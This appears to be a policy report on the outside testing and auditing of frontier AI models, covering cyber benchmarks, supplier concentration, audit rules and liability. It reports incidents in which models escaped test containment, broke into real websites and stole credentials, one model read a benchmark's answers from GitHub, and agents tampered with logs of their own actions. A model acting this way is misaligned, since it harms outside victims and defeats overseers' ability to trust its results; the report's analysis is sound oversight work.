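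The number of tokens a firm can use per minute can limit its work more than cost does. In its April tests, AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens per run. If 5,000 runs each used that many, the total would be 500 billion. At the 40 million tokens a minute that METR and Redwood had on their first visit to OpenAI, the runs would take almost nine days, three times as long as Irregular's longest usual turnaround. At the 400 million a minute they had on their last visit, the runs would take about 21 hours.

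Developers could ease this limit more quickly than any other, because they decide how fast an assessor can use their models. Assessors can also waste less of that access by ending tests once the estimate is precise enough, as UK AISI's optstop tool does.

### Tests that models outgrow

UK AISI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly a hard test can become an easy one. Its earlier simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the institute published that result within weeks.

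The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, and nobody had planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

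The result is limited because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test was still useful because it showed a large difference between generations, with GPT-5.6 Sol failing every attempt. But Zero Energy can't show whether the next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, except by its speed or cost.

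In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, that length slightly more than doubles while a team spends five months building a test, so the team has to design the test for models well beyond the current ones. The institute has since found that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

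Irregular's own tests are at different stages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises: network attacks, average success | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: avoiding detection, average success | 51% | 52% |
| Longer attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
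| Current software and devices, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Two of the three groups of short exercises can no longer show improvement. The challenges using current software and devices leave more room for improvement, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. It is hard to tell how long that will last, because the firm sorts challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions have been unreliable. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

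Tests on real software may stay useful longer because the targets keep changing, but they also create more work. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular has to report them to the organisations that can fix them. Preparing these reports probably requires some of the same specialists who build new tests.

### One supplier for four developers

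Irregular's open internet connection affected OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because all four used the firm. Irregular also helped build some of UK AISI's tests and worked with the institute on computing budgets, so a mistaken assumption at the firm could also influence a government test meant as an independent check.

Irregular wasn't responsible for every incident, however. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also describes a case at Frontier Security, a US testing firm. The firm was evaluating Kimi K3 with UK AISI's benchmark software and had allowed a few internet connections for software maintenance. One of them led to GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the model downloaded the benchmark and read the answers.

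Frontier's case shows that a second firm may fail in the same way as the first. Firms that use the same free software can share its weaknesses, such as an answer key that anyone can download. Developers who want a second opinion should therefore ask whether the second firm has its own tasks and network.

Concentration also makes pauses more disruptive. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI said on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after several of its teams had spent time improving security. For part of that period, Anthropic had neither its usual outside cyber tests nor AISI's highest-risk ones.

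### More firms or fewer

One argument for more firms is that they would fail separately. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of a serious containment fault in a year, the faults are independent, and a fault affects all of that firm's clients.

| | One firm tests for all four developers | Each developer has its own firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 10% | 0.01% |
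| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With more firms, faults would occur more often, but each would affect fewer developers. The average number of affected developers would stay the same, so companies outside the tests would be no safer. The main benefit is that the other firms could continue testing while one repairs its systems. A single supplier also has an advantage in a crisis, since Irregular could warn several developers about the same fault within days.

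Competition is a better argument, because a developer with several suppliers could demand live monitoring or proof that a network is sealed, and move its work elsewhere if a firm refused. Irregular's clients have had less choice, which may be one reason they stayed after the incidents.

One argument for having fewer firms is that experts are scarce. A new firm would probably recruit from Irregular, UK AISI or the developers, so adding firms might not increase the amount of testing much. New firms would also have less experience, and their chance of a fault might be higher than the 10% assumed in the table. Each would need access to unreleased models without their usual safeguards, which would give thieves another set of credentials to steal.

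Two or three well-equipped firms would probably be better than one or ten, because they would provide a replacement and a second opinion without spreading access very widely. SpecterOps' work on Zero Energy suggests that some of the extra skill could come from conventional security companies, which already employ people who know how to attack and defend a corporate network. These companies could build test networks without access to an unreleased model.

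### Demand from new audits

The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Neither the announcement nor the Illinois requirement shows how much work the audits will involve, but METR's work at Anthropic gives two rough comparisons.

METR's study of AI research there took nearly 140 person-days. If each of the six audits took as long, together they would take about 840 person-days, or roughly four people working for a year of 220 days. Doing all six in the same three months would take about 13 people. If each company instead had a permanent team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, almost three-quarters as many as Irregular employs.

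The annual audits in Illinois would require another 840 person-days a year if they covered the same six companies, took as long, and couldn't reuse the earlier work. The number of companies is a guess.

These totals are small for the audit industry but large for frontier testing. Assurance firms such as Schellman have many more auditors to draw on and could check whether a company follows its own procedures. They would need specialists only for questions about what a model can do or how it behaves. If auditors have to answer those questions too, they will compete for the same few specialists that developers need for release tests.

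### How other security firms handle a surge

Companies can often delay an ordinary penetration test until a quieter month, but a breach needs an immediate response. Incident-response firms therefore sell priority in advance through retainers. Clients use leftover retainer hours for exercises, which gives responders paid work when there are few emergencies. If a client's first choice is busy, it can also turn to another firm on its insurer's approved list.

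Model testing falls between the two. A developer knows roughly when it hopes to release a model, but it may not want to tell a firm that also works for its rivals, and several releases can arrive together. The developer could reserve testers for a range of dates, as with a retainer, and pay for them even if the release slips. It could also approve a second firm and inspect its test network before an emergency.

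The firms could do more without hiring anyone if they had more time. With ten working days instead of three, the 1,250 hours of reading would need 16 people instead of 52. The developer would have to finish the model earlier or release it later, and a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to give up a week.

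## Accreditation, audit rules and liability

A developer is more likely to give assessors an extra week if its competitors have to do the same, and rules for outside audits could require this of all of them. The rules that governments had adopted or negotiated by early December 2026 cover what developers must arrange in more detail than who may do the audits. They also leave much of the law on liability for harm to third parties unsettled.

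### Tests, audits and certificates

A test measures what a system does under stated conditions, so a success sets a lower bound on its ability.

An audit compares an organisation with a set of criteria, such as a law, a published standard or its own promises. The auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. In a SOC 2 examination, for example, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

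A certification is a formal statement, made after an audit, that an organisation meets a standard. It reduces the audit's result to a yes or no.

In accreditation, a supervising body, such as the UK's national accreditation service, checks that a certification firm is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

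| | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What the model did under these conditions | Whether the developer will act on the result |
| Audit | Whether the organisation met the criteria in the period examined | Whether the criteria were strict enough |
| Certification | That the organisation met a standard, within a stated scope | How narrowly it passed, and anything outside the scope |
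| Accreditation | That a supervising body found the assessor competent and impartial | Whether a particular assessment was right |

The open connection at Irregular shows why a client may need both an audit and a technical test. In spring 2026, an auditor could have confirmed that the firm had a procedure for checking invented company names, and the connection would still have been open. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have exposed it almost at once. But that test only shows the state of the network at that moment, so a client also needs an audit to confirm that someone repeats the test before every run.

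### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI committed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In December, the White House listed xAI as SpaceX.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

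- controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

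Large companies organise financial auditing in much the same way. The board committee matters because it gives an outside auditor someone to report to besides the managers who run the controls.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

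The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they need are in place. An auditor hired in December could start with the company's existing policies. The auditor could also help write the new standards, but it would then be judging its own work when it audited the company against them.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which an assurance firm could do largely from records and interviews. But in the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds like ongoing work on the models themselves, which few assurance firms have the staff to do.

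Neither text, as reported, sets qualifications for the auditor or defines independence. An accounting firm, a non-profit such as METR and a commercial tester such as Irregular could all plausibly claim to qualify. Each developer can therefore apply its own definition of independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence, but another signatory could accept an assessor that earns most of its income from that signatory.

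The accord has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine such complex models, a doubt that applies to the auditors the companies had just promised to hire.

Breaking a public commitment could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Duball points out that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. It is untested whether failing to hire a suitable auditor would count as deceiving consumers.

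A voluntary agreement has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have auditors three months after signing. The text allows for later laws, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitments as a start. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball, so the first binding American rules have come from the states.

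### Audits and incident reports under state law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Their value will depend on the auditor's access to the models and to the people who make decisions about them.

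California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no qualifications for those evaluators and no test of their independence, so the disclosures may not show whether they were free to criticise the developer.

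Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
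- a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The break-ins during tests at Irregular probably fell outside this definition, since they caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify because some agents tried to tamper with logs of their own actions. OpenAI would have had to decide whether this was deception as the law describes it. Any report of either incident would have gone to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to also warn the owner of a hacked system.

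New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires an annual audit. These laws apply to model developers, so a company such as Irregular is unlikely to have reporting duties of its own. A developer therefore needs a contract that requires its tester to report problems in time for the developer to meet the deadline.

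### The European code of practice

Of these rules, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes an outside evaluator most fully. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires all developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and signatories can use the code to show they comply. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules on such models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

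Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, it must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

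A strict reading of financial dependence could exclude a testing firm that earns much of its income from one developer. The code sets no percentage, and the developer is the first to judge whether its evaluator qualifies.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception allows for the shortage of testers, but it also gives developers a reason to offer terms that few good evaluators would accept. The EU's AI Office can question a decision to skip the evaluation when it reviews the developer's report.

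The code's reporting rules fit the 2026 incidents better than California's do. A signatory should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if nobody was hurt. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Unlike METR, those experts wouldn't need the developer's invitation, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

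### The auditors' objection

Two assurance companies have complained that the White House accord lacks rules for companies like them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who can carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

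Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Readers should doubt the firm's objectivity if it helped to design the controls, and customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system if major risks fell outside the scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and a second body to review the quality of assessments.

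In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN calls for rules for auditors. He argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who can otherwise be undercut by competitors that do less.

Both companies would profit from a rule that only accredited firms could audit frontier developers. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN lists ISO 42001 audits and penetration tests among its services alongside its staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*. Such a rule might also exclude METR or a university group that knows far more about how models behave.

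The complaint is still correct about the accord, and Sullivan is right that undercutting is a problem. In Gujarat, plants could hire auditors who charged too little to take all the measurements. Desai also concedes that assurance firms can't do the whole job, since technical evaluators understand the models while auditors understand controls and evidence. A sensible rule would require the audit team to have both kinds of skill but allow them to come from different firms.

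### SOC 2 with AI tests added

One new service tries to combine these skills by pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An accountant examines the company's controls, while technical tests check how its agents behave. Desai reports that the tests recur every quarter. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the criteria for SOC 2, offers the service jointly with AIUC, the company that wrote AIUC-1 and also arranges insurance for AI agents.

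Quarterly tests suit AI much better than an annual check. ISO certificates usually run for three years, with a smaller audit each year. OpenAI released at least four major models in 2026, and at that rate a dozen more could come out before a three-year certificate expired.

AIUC-1 was designed mainly for companies that build or buy AI agents and want to know whether the agents leak data or take actions they shouldn't. Passing it provides little evidence about whether an unreleased frontier model could break into a defended network. The insurance link gives AIUC a reason to want accurate results, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, but also a reason to sell more certificates.

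### Levels of assurance

AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes audits of frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define a frontier audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, protection against theft and how the developer makes safety decisions.

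Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's findings. The first, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI generally, resembles the outside testing that developers already commission, with limited time and access. The second is their recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at the higher levels need more access and take less on trust. The fourth level is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty, so it has to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The methods needed for the highest levels don't yet exist.

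The levels would help readers compare METR's inquiries. Its review of Anthropic's misalignment report used only the company's internal document, so it would probably rank at or below the lowest level. The eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic drew on interviews and internal data and was closer to the second level.

However, an assurance level could mislead people if it is reported alone. The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a developer could receive a high-assurance audit that found its safeguards inadequate. It might then advertise the level and leave out the findings. An audit summary should therefore give both.

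The levels also can't determine who may award them. A careless auditor could claim the second level after doing only first-level work, so someone would have to check. This is the usual argument for accreditation, which penetration testing has had for about 20 years.

### What accreditation did for penetration testing

CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, accredits security-testing companies and examines individual testers. It reviews a company's procedures, staff vetting and handling of client data, among other things. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a separate scheme, CHECK, under which it approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. A qualified team leader must direct each CHECK test.

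Accreditation schemes help clients who can't judge technical skill themselves. An accredited firm has shown some competence to an outside assessor, and it can lose its status if it misbehaves. Frontier developers have less need for this evidence of competence, since their own staff can usually judge a tester's skill. The public, regulators and smaller developers would gain more from it.

Exams can also fail to measure a tester's skill. In August 2020, someone posted files online that included detailed notes on CREST exams. NCC Group, a large British testing company, confirmed that some of its internal training material had leaked. The notes would have let a candidate prepare for particular questions without learning the wider skill. Clients therefore had less reason to treat a pass as evidence of competence, although the notes don't prove that any individual cheated.

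An exam for AI evaluators would have the same weakness and would go out of date faster. An examiner might hide faults in a practice environment and see whether candidates found them. Once candidates had told others what the faults were, the examiner would need a new environment, which few people can build.

In *The simulated security assessment ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr examined the industry's standards through 54 interviews with testing providers, clients and coordinating bodies. They found that standardisation might be useful, but mostly outside the technical testing that people usually want to standardise. The main market failures came at the beginning and end of an engagement, and left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. A client might not know what kind of test it was buying, or be able to compare different firms' reports.

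The study is ten years old and depends on what the interviewees chose to report, but its main finding fits the events of 2026 well. Irregular's staff were skilled enough to build tests for the world's most capable models. The problem began with an assumption about internet access that the firm and its client hadn't properly agreed on. The Iowa courthouse arrests followed a similar misunderstanding over scope. An exam in hacking would not have prevented either incident, but a standard form recording who had checked each connection might have prevented Irregular's.

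A reporting standard could require firms to state, at the end of an engagement, both the share of tasks solved and the average success rate, as well as the number of attempts and which safeguards the developer had switched off.

#### Supervised tests of banks

Bank regulators help oversee security tests as well as accrediting testers. Under CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014, testers from accredited firms use known attackers' methods against a financial institution's live systems. Accredited firms also supply the intelligence about likely attackers, and the regulator helps set the scope and review the results. The European Central Bank introduced a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

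This arrangement addresses a weakness in the White House accord by preventing a bank from quietly choosing a harmless scope and presenting the result as a thorough test. After a TIBER-EU test, the bank has to plan how it will fix the weaknesses found, and the authority confirms that the test followed the framework rather than giving a simple pass or fail.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial institutions that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. The largest banks must use external testers. Those testers need suitable expertise, a good reputation, and either accreditation or adherence to a formal code of conduct. They must also provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of testing, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

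An AI version would need a regulator with enough staff to question the scope a developer sets for a test. UK AISI could probably do this, but CAISI would struggle with its present budget. Timing is also a problem, because banks plan these tests over months and a developer may allow only three days. No known trial like the one in Gujarat has measured how much accreditation or supervision improves security tests, so the case for these schemes rests on experience and on the plausible idea that a firm works more carefully when a supervisor can question it.

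Accreditation alone would probably do little to make outside AI tests trustworthy. It would screen out incompetent firms, but the best-documented failures happened at a leading specialist and a respected government institute. Supervising the scope, containment and reporting of tests would address those failures more directly.

### Computer-misuse law and harm to outsiders

A developer and a testing firm can agree in advance which of them will pay if a test goes wrong. The owner of a website hacked during the test is not part of that agreement, so they need a legal claim against the developer, the testing firm or both.

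The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Under settled law, permission has to come from someone with authority over the computer, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had that authority.

Intention is the harder element to prove. Nobody has suggested that staff at either company wanted Claude to enter a real business, but the models' own reasoning is more incriminating. According to Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that analysed the incidents, Mythos 5 considered that publishing its software package might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. One reason it gave was that the calendar showed the year 2026.

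A person who reasoned like this might have trouble denying knowledge of the risk. But a model isn't a legal person, and no court is known to have decided whether to treat its reasoning as the knowledge or intention of the company that runs it. Victims also can't sue under the same statute over negligent software design, so a claim that the developer trained its model badly would need another legal basis.

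Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises a similar problem, because its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. UK AISI's staff deliberately gave their agents internet access, but that does not mean they knew an agent would attack someone. A tester who did the same today, after reading the institute's report, would find it harder to claim that an attack was unexpected.

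The first test in court may be a California class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, brought by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow. According to Duball, it alleges a violation of the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argues that the models' autonomy isn't a sufficient defence. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, supports that argument by preventing defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and the defendant can dispute causation or argue that others share the blame.

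OpenAI ran that evaluation itself, so even a clear ruling might not settle how responsibility divides when a contractor runs the test.

### Negligence and the contractor problem

Negligence may suit these incidents better, because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended the break-in. A victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

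Lack of care may be the easiest of these to argue in Irregular's case, since Anthropic has acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. A plaintiff would use such evidence to show that the harm was foreseeable.

The improvements that companies announced afterwards are less useful to a plaintiff, because American federal courts generally don't allow later safety measures as evidence of earlier negligence. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. Those measures could still affect what courts expect of future testers. Once the leading developers check for open connections before every run, a firm that doesn't will struggle to argue that its practice is reasonable.

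The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. A hacked company may spend heavily on investigators without suffering any injury or physical damage, and American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. California's Supreme Court refused it in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when local businesses sued over income lost after a large gas leak. A company whose records Claude deleted might argue that it had lost property, but not all courts treat data as property.

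The victim's own weak security could also reduce the damages awarded. Irregular says that the real website in its best-known incident lacked several common protections, and a defendant might use this to argue that the owner was partly at fault. That seems a weak excuse for an unauthorized attack, but juries in many states could consider it.

A developer could argue that its contractor was at fault. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. Exceptions include work that is inherently dangerous without special precautions, and cases in which the client was careless in choosing or supervising the contractor. Running an unreleased model without its usual safeguards might fall under the first exception, but no court is known to have applied it to an AI test.

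### Indemnities, notice and insurance

An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to cover another's losses. A penetration-testing client may promise to cover third-party claims if it gave the tester a wrong list of targets. The same approach could work for AI tests, with the security firm covering losses from a faulty network and the developer covering losses that result from false information about its model or from its request that the firm work without certain safeguards.

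Many incidents would involve both a faulty network and the model's own behaviour, as those at Irregular did. The contract should therefore set a default split of costs for when neither party can show which cause mattered more. Neither Irregular nor its clients have published their terms, so outsiders don't know whether they had agreed on such a split.

An indemnity doesn't reduce the victim's rights, because the victim isn't a party to it. It only moves the cost between the two companies afterwards, and only if the company that gave it can pay. A large claim could exceed what a firm of Irregular's size could pay, so a victim would have more reason to sue the developer.

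Victims also have to find out that they have a claim. Lowenstein Sandler stresses that the companies whose models caused these incidents held the main evidence but reviewed it only after an unrelated event prompted them. The law firm advises businesses to ask whether their contracts with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches them.

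That advice helps only companies that already have a contract with one of the parties. It doesn't help outsiders such as the security company whose scanner ran the harmful package during routine malware checks. The model then used credentials stolen from that company to enter more of its systems. A developer could promise in its contract with the tester to notify any affected outsider, but the outsider might not be able to enforce a promise between two other companies. A legal duty to notify would be more reliable.

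Insurance could address the shortage of money, as it does in European bank testing. Legislators or developers could require every AI testing firm to insure against harm to third parties, including harm that a model causes without anyone's instruction. Insurers would have very little evidence for pricing that cover, because no claim over a model's escape from a contractor's test is known to have reached judgment.
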